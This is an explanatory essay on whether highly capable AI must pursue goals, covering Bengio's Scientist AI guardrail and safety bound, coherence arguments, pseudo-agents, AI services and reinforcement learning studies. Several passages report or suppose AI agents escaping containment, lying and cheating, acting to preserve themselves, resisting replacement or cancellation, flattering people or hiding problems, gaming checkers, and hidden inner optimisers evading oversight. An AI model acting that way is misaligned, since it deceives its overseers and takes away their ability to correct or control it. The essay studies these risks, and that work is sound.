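The 2025 proposal described a machine with no built-in situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. Critics doubted this, because a powerful system that generates theories about the world would probably also generate theories about itself. In the 2026 design, the guardrail works only if Q can forecast the effects of its own answers, so Q's safety has to come from never having been rewarded for steering outcomes, rather than from ignorance of its circumstances.

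Bengio and colleagues also give a stricter, mathematical version of the requirement. It concerns swapping the labels of futures that the starting probabilities treat as equally likely. If training turns predictor A into predictor B with a certain probability, it must turn the relabelled A into the relabelled B with the same probability, so training cannot favour one of those futures over another.

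Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast influences the odds. A predictor that steers the number towards +5 has to push it up when it is at 0. The mirror image of this predictor pushes the number down from 0 towards −5. A predictor that is unaffected by swapping up and down can't do either, but it can steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. They mention this exception, and also say that the strict version is hard to check from a system's behaviour and that its exact relation to the plain version needs more work.

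### The safety bound

Even if training meets the requirement, it starts with a random network that makes many errors, and it never quite reaches its target. Some of the predictors it produces along the way might be dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability of this at every step of training.

They first fix a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. They then group predictors into loss bands. The loss is the training error, so all the predictors in a band are about equally far from the target. The bound is:

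probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

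The proof takes only a few lines because the bound follows almost directly from the definitions. Showing that the two quantities are small is more difficult.

For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm needs many errors that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 healthy users, with 100 dangerous turns in each conversation, so its guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 turns. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of misjudging every turn would be 10^−20,000.

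They offer this tiny number only to convey the scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small almost entirely because it does assume independence. A network does not learn its answers to 10,000 similar questions separately, so a single false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could lead it to misjudge most of the turns at once. The relevant probability would then be that of acquiring the belief.

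For C_bad, the argument is that training should not favour dangerous predictors, since nothing rewards them for the harm. It could favour them only if danger happened to correlate with something that does affect training, such as how the error changes when the predictor's parameters change slightly.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove it. Sampling random networks would not help much, because the bands that matter contain accurate networks and almost all random ones are very inaccurate.

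### The bound with invented numbers

An appendix to the 2026 paper breaks the bound into smaller parts. Within a single loss band, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most

exp(K + K_μ + log N − d·Ψ)

where exp means e raised to the power in brackets. The first three terms make danger more likely, and the last makes it less likely. The values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
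|---|---|---|
| K | How much training could concentrate on dangerous predictors by accident, as a logarithm | 100 |
| K_μ | How much the random starting networks favour dangerous predictors, compared with an even spread, as a logarithm | 0 |
| log N | The natural logarithm of the number of error patterns that could cause the harm | 100 |
| d | The number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ | 10,000 |
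| m | The number of independent errors that have to occur together | 100 |
| v | The share of a predictor's total squared error that must fall on those m errors | 0.05 |

Ψ (psi) measures how rare the dangerous patterns are, and it depends on d, m and v. The calculation is simplest in the isotropic case, where a predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction. On average, the dangerous directions then contain m/d of the squared error, which here is 1%. A dangerous predictor needs 5%. The formula is

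Ψ = ½ [v ln(v ÷ m/d) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) ÷ (1 − m/d))]

The first term in the brackets is 0.05 × ln 5, or about 0.0805. The second is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99), or about −0.0392. Half their sum, multiplied by 10,000, gives a d·Ψ of about 206.

With K at 100, the exponent is 100 + 0 + 100 − 206.5, or about −6.5, and the bound is about 0.0016, which would be reassuring. Raising K to 110 brings the exponent to about +3.5 and the bound to about 35, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Lowering v from 0.05 to 0.04 has a larger effect. It reduces d·Ψ to about 130, which makes the bound useless even with K at 100.

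Bengio and colleagues expect K and log N to be of roughly the same order as m. This estimate is too rough to establish whether the bound is reassuring or useless. If m is 100, for example, both 100 and 110 are of the same order as m.

They also expect d to be astronomically large, but this makes such small differences irrelevant only if the share of error needed for harm doesn't shrink as d grows. If d rises to 100,000 and nothing else changes, so that harm still requires 5% of the error to fall on the 100 dangerous directions, d·Ψ grows to about 7,400 and no plausible K would matter. But those directions now contain only 0.1% of the error on average. If five times that average is still enough to cause harm, v falls to 0.005 and d·Ψ is about 203, slightly less than before.

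So the safety result rests on assumptions that nobody has measured. It could be even weaker outside the isotropic case. Bengio and colleagues warn that Ψ could collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. They propose a test for K, in which researchers would compare predictors with similar losses to see whether anything available to the training process, such as the direction of the next adjustment, predicts which ones behave dangerously.

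### What the safety argument excludes

The bound covers only danger that arises from hidden goals or similar coordinated errors in the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, so the theorem doesn't cover a person who gets an honest predictor to help with a weapon, although the guardrail may stop him. They also exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the data contain nothing about a new hazard, Q can give that hazard a low probability even without a hidden goal.

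The theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior, not by what would actually happen. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that the guardrail would be safe if Q matched that posterior. Even this assumption is uncertain, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to something harmful.

They also leave out agents built on top of the predictor. They answer the objection that useful AI must run experiments and use tools by having the scaffold or human staff do these things, but they do not design such a system or analyse what happens when several predictors interact.

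### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Some researchers worry that training a network for accuracy could produce an inner optimiser, a part of the network that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. It might predict well only as long as doing so helped it reach that goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that if training reached its target exactly, Q would equal the posterior, so no other goal could influence its predictions. Before that point, they argue, an inner optimiser could do harm only by making Q underestimate danger in a coordinated way, and the bound already covers such a pattern, whatever its cause.

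The reply is therefore only as strong as the bound. Random errors rarely line up, but an inner optimiser would line them up on purpose, so it matters how many accurate predictors contain one. If Yudkowsky is right that understanding the world and steering it are closely related skills, accurate predictors may often contain machinery for steering. If some of that machinery served harmful goals, R_shell could be large in the very bands that training targets. If Ngo is right that the two skills are separable, R_shell could be tiny. The mathematics of the 2026 paper does not settle their disagreement.

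A related worry is that a system's answers might leave out something it has learned. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues' reply depends on the relabelling, which lets people ask Q whether X is true, and not just what somebody would say about X. The Explainer must also list what an answer depends on, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Bengio and colleagues expect that if a hidden schemer were the real explanation for something, and Q could put this into words, the schemer would appear among the explanations.

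They concede that this is only a partial solution. A network may contain knowledge that it cannot express as statements, which no one would find by reading its explanations. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that this is good enough for safety, because the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. But withholding can still make a guardrail fail. If Q has learned that a plan is dangerous but its stated probability doesn't reflect this, the scaffold will let the plan through.

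### When a classifier of chess moves plays chess

Critics of the 2025 proposal pointed out that a program that classifies chess moves seems to be both a goal-free classifier and a goal-directed chess program.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues had already built such a classifier for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This gave them about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict which of 128 ranges between 0% and 100% each estimate fell in.

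In training, the network only classified moves and never played a game. To make it play, the researchers had it score every legal move and then played the highest-scoring one. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It had no program for exploring future moves, and memorisation cannot explain these results, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

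Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, consider "grandmaster" too strong a word for networks of this kind, since ratings from fast online games run well above those from ordinary tournaments. Searching ahead also still improves play. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament between programs, Leela Chess Zero was rated 2418 when it used only its network's evaluations and 2858 when it also searched. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the two strongest kinds of chess engine both search.

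By the behavioural definition, the classifier combined with the rule "play the highest-scoring move" is as goal-directed as any other chess program, but the goal comes from the rule. If a programmer changed "highest" to "lowest", the program would play to lose, even though the classifier is the same.

Defenders of the predictor can point out that the network would give a move the same score whether the researchers planned to play it, ignore it or do the opposite. An agent in the dangerous sense would adapt its answers to the person reading them so that it got the result it preferred.

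Consequence-invariance makes the same distinction. It allows the training used by Ruoss and colleagues, whose network learned from a fixed set of estimates and was never rewarded for winning. Miłosz and colleagues started with a network that had learned to imitate Leela's search, then had it play against itself and rewarded it for good results. Consequence-invariance forbids this second stage. After about 2,000 steps of self-play training, the network solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength was the same or slightly higher. Someone watching the two versions play would have trouble telling which one had learned from winning.

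Chess is a favourable case for the predictor because Stockfish, a program that does search for winning moves, could supply billions of good estimates. Producing them took the equivalent of about 8,900 days of computing. The predictor learned from the results of that search, so it did not have to discover good moves for itself. Open problems in science have no comparable source of good estimates.

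Scientist AI could become an agent in the same way as the chess classifier. Each day, a user could list a thousand things a company might do, ask Q how likely each is to double the company's profits, and have a short program carry out the most promising one. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if the predictor inside it is not. They want such a system's goals to be in code that people can read, with the guardrail checking each action. But anyone with a copy of Q can write the program without the guardrail.

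## The view that goal pursuit is a matter of degree and design

Some researchers accept that useful AI systems will often act towards ends, but deny that such systems must become single-minded pursuers of one lasting goal. They think that how hard a system pursues something, for how long and by what means depends on how people design and train it. For example, if a company asked Q each day which option on a list would be most profitable, and then carried it out, the company would have a system that acts towards an end. But the system would do nothing about profits between one day's list and the next, and would never look for options that nobody had listed. These researchers think very capable AI in general could be limited in similar ways.

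For about fifteen years, people who disagreed with this view could appeal to the coherence argument from decision theory. According to this argument, someone can lead an agent that makes inconsistent choices into a guaranteed loss, so capable agents should come to behave as if they were maximising a single quantity.

### The coherence argument

That quantity is expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To value a gamble, the agent multiplies each possible result's number by its probability and adds up the products. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an orange is worth two apples to you and a plum is worth half an apple. For one apple, somebody will toss a coin and give you an orange if it lands heads or three plums if it lands tails. The toss is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 apples,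 so you should accept.

Capable agents can be expected to choose this way because of what can happen to agents that don't. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson begins *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with an academic in 1955 who could have any of three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank matters more to her than $500. But the $1,000 difference between A and C matters more to her than rank, so she prefers C to A.

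She starts with contract A. The dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges her $20 each time. She made each swap because she preferred the new contract, but she now has A again and $60 less. Her preferences haven't changed, so the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

If she knew about all three offers in advance, she could avoid this outcome. She would foresee that taking B leads to paying for A, so she would stop at C, which she prefers to A even after paying $20. Gustafsson prevents this by putting the payment first. In the dean's terms, she can pay $20 now to keep A and hear no more offers. If she refuses, the dean will offer B, and if she refuses that, he will offer C. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take C over A at the last offer, so refusing B means getting C. She prefers B to C, so refusing to pay means getting B. She would rather have A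 and lose $20, so she pays for a contract she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

Yudkowsky grants that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. But he suggests that people would be unable to spot the mistakes a powerful AI still made, so it would look to us as if it maximised expected utility. He also says that the mathematics doesn't determine what the agent values. The danger is supposed to come from the maximising, because more resources would help a thorough maximiser pursue nearly any goal.

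### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every possible system maximises some utility function. Suppose we know what a system would do in every situation. We can then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

where a history is everything that has happened so far. The system always takes the action that scores 1, so it maximises U perfectly.

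One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. If each twitch scores one point, no other behaviour would score as many. Nobody can pump money out of the robot, because it has no preferences to exploit. But it isn't goal-directed, since it doesn't bring about any particular outcome or try to overcome obstacles. A reader suggested that such a robot might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah answered that he had in mind something like motors connected to a random number generator. That robot isn't trying to twitch, so if it breaks, it stops twitching.

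We therefore can't predict what an AI will do from the coherence theorem alone. Shah thinks even an intelligent system could lack goals, since it might contain an excellent model of the world that had no influence on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about people, and the coherence argument was supposed to work without such facts.

Shah's construction relies on utility functions over whole histories, and people do care about histories. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that a traveller who buys a return ticket ends up back at home with less money, but isn't worried if the airline claims to have money-pumped him. Gustafsson has to limit how finely outcomes can be distinguished by their histories. Otherwise the academic could say that getting A after refusing a free A is a different outcome from A, and no choice would ever count as irrational.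 He proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This may preserve the money pump as a test of rationality, but it doesn't show whether a trained machine will draw the same distinctions.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's mathematics but looks for a narrower claim, that a system will seem goal-directed to you if it is useful to you to model it as a maximiser. A strong chess program passes this test because someone who knows only that it plays to win can predict that it will beat a beginner, without being able to predict its moves. The twitching robot fails because its utility function is only a list of what it does.

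### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the theorems people had cited for the claim and found that none supports it. The best known, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four conditions, and does not concern losing money. Some of the others concern guaranteed losses, but they either restrict only the agent's beliefs or assume part of what they would need to prove.

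Thornley most doubts completeness, the condition that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. His counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither. If she were exactly indifferent, adding one dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg, but it may well not. Thornley calls this lack of preference without exact indifference a preferential gap.

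She can keep a trader from exploiting the gap by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Suppose she has the egg and the trader offers the album for it. She has no preference either way, so she might accept. If the trader then offers her the egg back, minus a dollar, she might accept again and end up a dollar poorer. The rule prevents this, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg she turned down. Thornley shows that, under some assumptions, this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences.

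Gustafsson thinks such rules also have problems. He assumes that the rational choice now depends only on what can still happen, whereas Thornley's rule depends on what the agent refused in the past. But this objection concerns what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking what advanced AI will be like. A developer could build a system that follows the rule even if a philosopher considered it irrational.

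Thornley's criticism doesn't apply to the academic with the three contracts, because it assumes that strict preferences aren't cyclic. It also doesn't rule out dangerous agents, since a system could have no preference between an egg and an album and still strongly prefer either to being switched off.

### Goals about outcomes

Yudkowsky replied that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. Training that scores an AI on later outcomes penalizes strategies that go in circles, and evolution does the same to animals. We could always say that an animal going in circles prefers to do so, but we rarely see animals behave that way.

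Another participant in the debate divided the argument into two parts. If an agent cares only about future outcomes and is extremely good at getting what it wants, it will want resources and resist interference. But we also need a reason to think that it cares about outcomes. Shah argues that the theorem doesn't provide one. Training for results can, and developers increasingly train models by rewarding answers that a program can check. This is the best reply to Shah because it restores the argument's force with a premise about how people build AI. Shah doesn't entirely reject that premise, since he has said that people are likely to build goal-directed agents. He objects only to the idea that a theorem shows this.

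The same participant imagined a pretend stock market in a school, where the pupils don't care how much play money they end up with and only want share prices to show funny numbers for a moment. Anyone who wanted to make a profit in this market could do so easily. Someone replied that the pupils would soon run out of money, after which consistent traders would dominate. This is true of a market, because people who trade badly lose their money, but the dispute is about whether AI training removes everything except a concern for outcomes.

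An agent can care about how it acts as well as about outcomes. Suppose one trading program pursues only profit, while another pursues profit but will not make trades its supervisor has forbidden. Both may be good traders, and neither needs to fall for a money pump, but only the first has a reason to get round the supervisor. Both fit the formal definition of a utility maximiser, so knowing that a program meets that definition is not enough to determine which kind it is. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales concludes that it is sometimes more important to work out what goals an advanced AI would have, if any, than to model its decision-making formally.

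### Utility maximisers and pseudo-agents

Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes a more modest claim about coherence in her 2021 article, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that a system that has some goals and notices it is wasting resources has a reason to make itself more consistent, so it may become more goal-directed over time.

But Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks how strong this force is and where it leads. In one of her examples, a system likes apples more than bananas, bananas exactly as much as oranges, oranges more than pears, and pears more than apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so it is as inconsistent as before. Grace suspects most repairs would work better than this one, but says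 she doesn't know.

She also thinks that people use "goal-directed" to mean different things. A utility maximiser always takes whatever action best serves one utility function, given its beliefs. It therefore has reason to control anything that affects the result. Red cubes could in principle satisfy both someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two will probably compete for it.

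Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximiser. Exact maximisation would take an impossible amount of computing, so every real agent is a pseudo-agent, humans included. Pseudo-agents differ in how close they come to maximising utility. A thermostat is at one end of the range, and a better one might also open and close the windows. A system near the other end would upgrade your house, pay for research and build a mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

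A "weak pseudo-agent" is less like a maximiser than a human is. It makes some outcome much more likely, but it doesn't search for new ways to bring that outcome about or alter itself to pursue it more consistently. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably and never think about improving itself, because none of its reflexes would lead it to do so.

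The reflex robot shows that weak pseudo-agents are possible, but it is poorly suited to difficult work. It is a plan written in advance, so Soares's argument about surprises applies to it. In a more relevant example, Grace imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable. They plan, forecast and look for advantages, but they don't build technology to manipulate everyone's brain, because their designers didn't train that kind of behaviour into them. These systems steer, as Soares says they must, but they use only certain means.

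Grace doubts the common expectation that companies will prefer maximisers because they get more done. She agrees that companies will pay for some goal-directedness, since it saves them from working out what to ask for at each step. But a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal is hard to use safely, and its smaller failures would cost its owner money long before any catastrophe. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. She therefore expects the most profitable systems to stop well short of maximising, though they will probably be more goal-directed than would be best for society, because people other than the owners bear some of the harm.

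If Grace is right, commercial pressure makes AI systems more goal-directed only up to a point, but nobody knows whether that point is below the level that would be dangerous. She says that both the strength of the pressure and the amount of goal-directedness needed for a disaster are empirical questions. Her argument also depends on owners noticing when a system goes too far. If they can't tell how a system gets its results, they have less reason to prefer one that follows the rules.

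### Many services in place of one agent

In Grace's account, each system's pursuit of goals is limited to some extent. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general ability doesn't have to be in a single system. He objected that studies of superintelligence had modelled AI on an idealised human decision maker, and proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems and what the systems do.

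Drexler's slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, set out the reasoning. Research and development produces AI systems, which perform tasks, or provide services. Research and development itself consists of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it. This speeds up the production of further AI services, and eventually automated development can supply services for practically any task. Drexler regards this ability to develop new services as general intelligence. This progress doesn't require a self-improving agent, though people could still order agents as one product among many. He called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

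Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A lasting agent doesn't have these limits. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah suggests that a series of services could handle a long project, each working for an hour. One writes a plan, and another carries out the next step and leaves instructions for whatever comes after it. Each may be goal-directed during its hour, but neither works towards anything beyond it.

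However, the parts may together act as one agent. If a planner and an executor took turns for nine months, they could build the pumping station despite the bankruptcy and the power shortage. The pair would be goal-directed by the behavioural definition, even though each part forgot everything at the end of its hour. Shah acknowledges that we could describe the services as maximising their total reward over all time. He doesn't want anyone to build a version that does this, because a slightly wrong goal would then be dangerous again.

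How much the division into services helps depends on how developers train them. If developers score each service only on its own hour's work, training does not reward it for protecting the project against the city. The target is in the written plan, where people can read and change it. If developers score the whole chain on whether the station works, training can teach the parts to cooperate towards that result, in which case the boundaries between them provide no protection. The boundaries may also matter less when one large model provides every service, because any tendency it acquired in training would be present in all of them.

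Ngo wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that he found the model interesting but was sceptical of many of its conclusions. Others objected that a system of services would have to be both efficient and safe, and that competition might push it towards behaving like an agent anyway. Four years after the report, Drexler thought his abstract model still fitted reality well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

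### An ability and a habit

Grace's Walmart systems and Drexler's services both assume that a system can be good at working towards goals without always doing so. Alignment researchers argued about this assumption in an online discussion. One of them had once believed that language models with a little extra training would remain safe however useful they became, but had come to think, much as Soares does, that useful superhuman abilities require goal-directedness.

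Someone replied that this conflates having a fixed goal with being able to work skilfully towards goals. A system with a fixed goal works towards it in every context, while for a system with only the ability, the context determines which goal it pursues, if any. They thought that great capability implies the ability but not the fixed goal, and that the fixed goal is much more obviously dangerous. Another participant made a similar point about effort. Being extremely good at research projects may require reasoning towards a goal, but it doesn't seem to require a habit of applying all available effort to it.

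The researcher who had changed his mind agreed up to a point, but thought a system with only the ability would be unstable. Someone who drops everything whenever he sees ice cream will do worse at his other projects, and will try to correct this weakness if he notices it. Someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays will regret it on Wednesday. Long projects would likewise give a system reasons to remove or combine goals that depend on context, though he said he did not know how strong those reasons would be.

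Both examples involve a person who already has lasting aims. The man who regrets what he did on Tuesday still wants money on Wednesday. A system whose goal ends with its task has nothing to regret afterwards, so by this argument it has a reason to be consistent during a task but not between tasks. The pressure to be consistent over time would be greater if tasks lasted for years, or if training rewarded the system for its combined results across many tasks.

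A more pessimistic participant denied any difference between the ability and the habit. In his view, a superhuman ability to do what people want means applying strong pressure to the world for as long as the AI can sustain it. An opponent answered that he was confusing what a system can do with what it does. The opponent said it is possible in principle to build a mind that wants to help and deliberately limits how much pressure it applies.

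Success on an assigned task can't show whether a system habitually pursues goals or is only able to. The two kinds of system should behave differently once the task no longer calls for effort.

| Situation | With the ability only | With the habit |
|---|---|---|
| The station works a month early and money is left over | Reports this and stops | Goes on spending to make the station more secure |
| The city cancels the project | Winds up the work | Delays the cancellation or works around it |
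| The city asks for a plan to remove the station | Plans this equally well | Plans it badly or protects the station |
| Nobody has given it a task | Pursues nothing in particular | Moves towards similar outcomes in unrelated settings |

The request to remove the station tests Christiano's claim that an adviser who can maximise X can also maximise Y. No single result would be conclusive. A system might buy spare pumps because it took "get the station running" to include keeping it running. It might also stop on command because it had recognised a test. Researchers would need to vary the wording, include cases where stopping would set back the original goal, and repeat the trials in settings where the system had no reason to suspect a test.

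Researchers could also compare successive models. If the ability to pursue goals tends to turn into a tendency to pursue them, more capable models should be more likely to keep working on a finished task, even when their developers have rewarded them for stopping. If goal pursuit is a matter of design, models trained to stop should still stop as their abilities grow.

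## Whether high capability depends on training for outcomes

Whether a model is only able to pursue goals or also tends to pursue them depends on its training. If most of the ability came from pretraining and most of the tendency from reinforcement learning, developers could skip reinforcement learning and lose little ability. But if difficult work requires reinforcement learning, the link Soares draws between long tasks and wanting would hold for models trained this way, even if other designs could avoid it.

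### Where goals could enter

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped containment and launched cyberattacks, Bengio published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, which describes how training might have caused the incidents. It begins with pretraining, in which models learn to imitate people's writing, including the pursuit of goals. Survival and control over one's circumstances are common themes in that writing.

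Bengio divides the reinforcement learning that follows into three kinds. In training for reasoning, the model writes a private chain of thought before answering a checkable problem, and it receives a reward if the answer is right. In agentic training, it receives rewards for completing tasks by using software tools or interacting with people. In alignment training, it receives rewards for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would.

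Each kind of training could teach a model something different. A model rewarded for right answers may learn to aim for whatever the checker accepts. Agentic training gives a model practice in choosing actions for their effects, which could lead it to adopt instrumental goals such as staying in operation. Bengio thinks this may explain why some models act to preserve themselves even though nobody gave them that goal. Alignment training rewards a model for pleasing people, which it can do by flattering them or hiding problems from them.

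Imitation and reinforcement learning are standard training stages, but Bengio presents their links to later misbehaviour as hypotheses. These are hard to test. He suggests, for example, that both stages contribute to self-preservation, so if a model resists replacement, researchers can't tell which stage was responsible unless they give the same test to copies of the model saved after each one.

Bengio also says that a trained system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. To predict how more capable systems will behave, he recommends asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. This recommendation assumes that training makes a system search for results that would be rewarded, when it might only instill habits that earned rewards, like the reflexes of Grace's household robot. Bengio describes the search as approximate and expects it to improve as models get larger and train for longer.

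### What a pretrained model can do in many attempts

Researchers study how much ability comes from pretraining by comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with a copy that has also had reinforcement learning. A single attempt at each problem can underestimate the base model, because it may solve some problems only occasionally. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

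Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success. The chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so pass@50 is about 92%. In practice, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. They then average the result over all the problems. A low average can hide very different patterns. If a model always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the rest, it also succeeds in 5% of attempts, but its pass@50 is still 5%.

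Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They used Llama-3.1-8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5 for mathematics. Training rewarded a model only if its final answer was right. In one experiment they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

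| Qwen2.5-7B | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the share of problems the model solved in one attempt, but slightly reduced the share it could solve in 256 attempts. The same pattern appeared across the benchmarks tested. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23.

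Some of those successes could be lucky guesses, since a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the successes in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests. But the programming models had already been trained to follow instructions before the comparison began, so those results are weaker evidence about pretraining alone.

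A smaller experiment gives similar evidence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved each one when given up to 64 attempts.

So for these models, reinforcement learning mainly made occasional success regular. This matters to the dispute about goals because a system that reaches a result only once in 20 attempts is hardly goal-directed by the behavioural definition. Training that makes it reliable may add little skill but still make it a much more effective agent.

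Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned through reinforcement learning. The chess classifier similarly learned from the results of Stockfish's search, so both models depended on a system that had pursued results, although neither was trained for results itself.

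### Better answers without further training

A high pass@256 is of limited use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests a method for getting one good answer from a base model without training it further or giving it a checker. The method relies on the model's own estimate of how likely each complete answer is.

Suppose a model can begin an answer in two ways. Opening A leads to one complete answer, with a probability of 40%. Opening B leads to three, each with a probability of 20%. Ordinary sampling begins with B 60% of the time. Karan and Du raise the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, which favours the most likely answers much more. The weights become 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for A and 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 for B, so the method begins with A about 84% of the time.

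Nobody can calculate this for every possible answer, so the method approximates it. It writes part of an answer, picks a random point and rewrites everything after that point. It then compares the likelihoods of the two versions to decide, partly at random, which to keep. After several such rewrites, it extends the answer and repeats the process.

The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, so the programming and science questions tested whether its benefits extended to other subjects.

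| | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, the new method produced about 87% of the improvement that reinforcement learning did. Much of that came from favouring likely words at each step, a standard setting called low temperature. The method needed nearly nine times as much generated text as ordinary sampling, so developers who skipped reinforcement learning would spend less on training but more each time somebody used the model.

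The differences were larger for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Its programming score rose from 21.3% to 73.2% with the new method and fell to 13.4% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. But its developer had already trained it to follow instructions, so its abilities didn't come from pretraining alone.

Base models are also becoming harder to define. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that some recent base models can solve difficult tasks without worked examples, though they rarely succeed on any single attempt. It also refers to a "reasoning stage" in developing its own base model. If the data for such a stage includes reasoning generated by models trained with reinforcement learning, some of the base model's ability could come from that training.

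### Problems that only the trained model solves

Other experiments have found abilities that the starting model did not show even in many attempts. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) based one experiment on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

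Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too. The model earned a reward only for a complete solution, and since it never produced one, training had nothing to reinforce. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 training steps, when the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely. The researchers then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. Almost nothing changed for about 450 more steps, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

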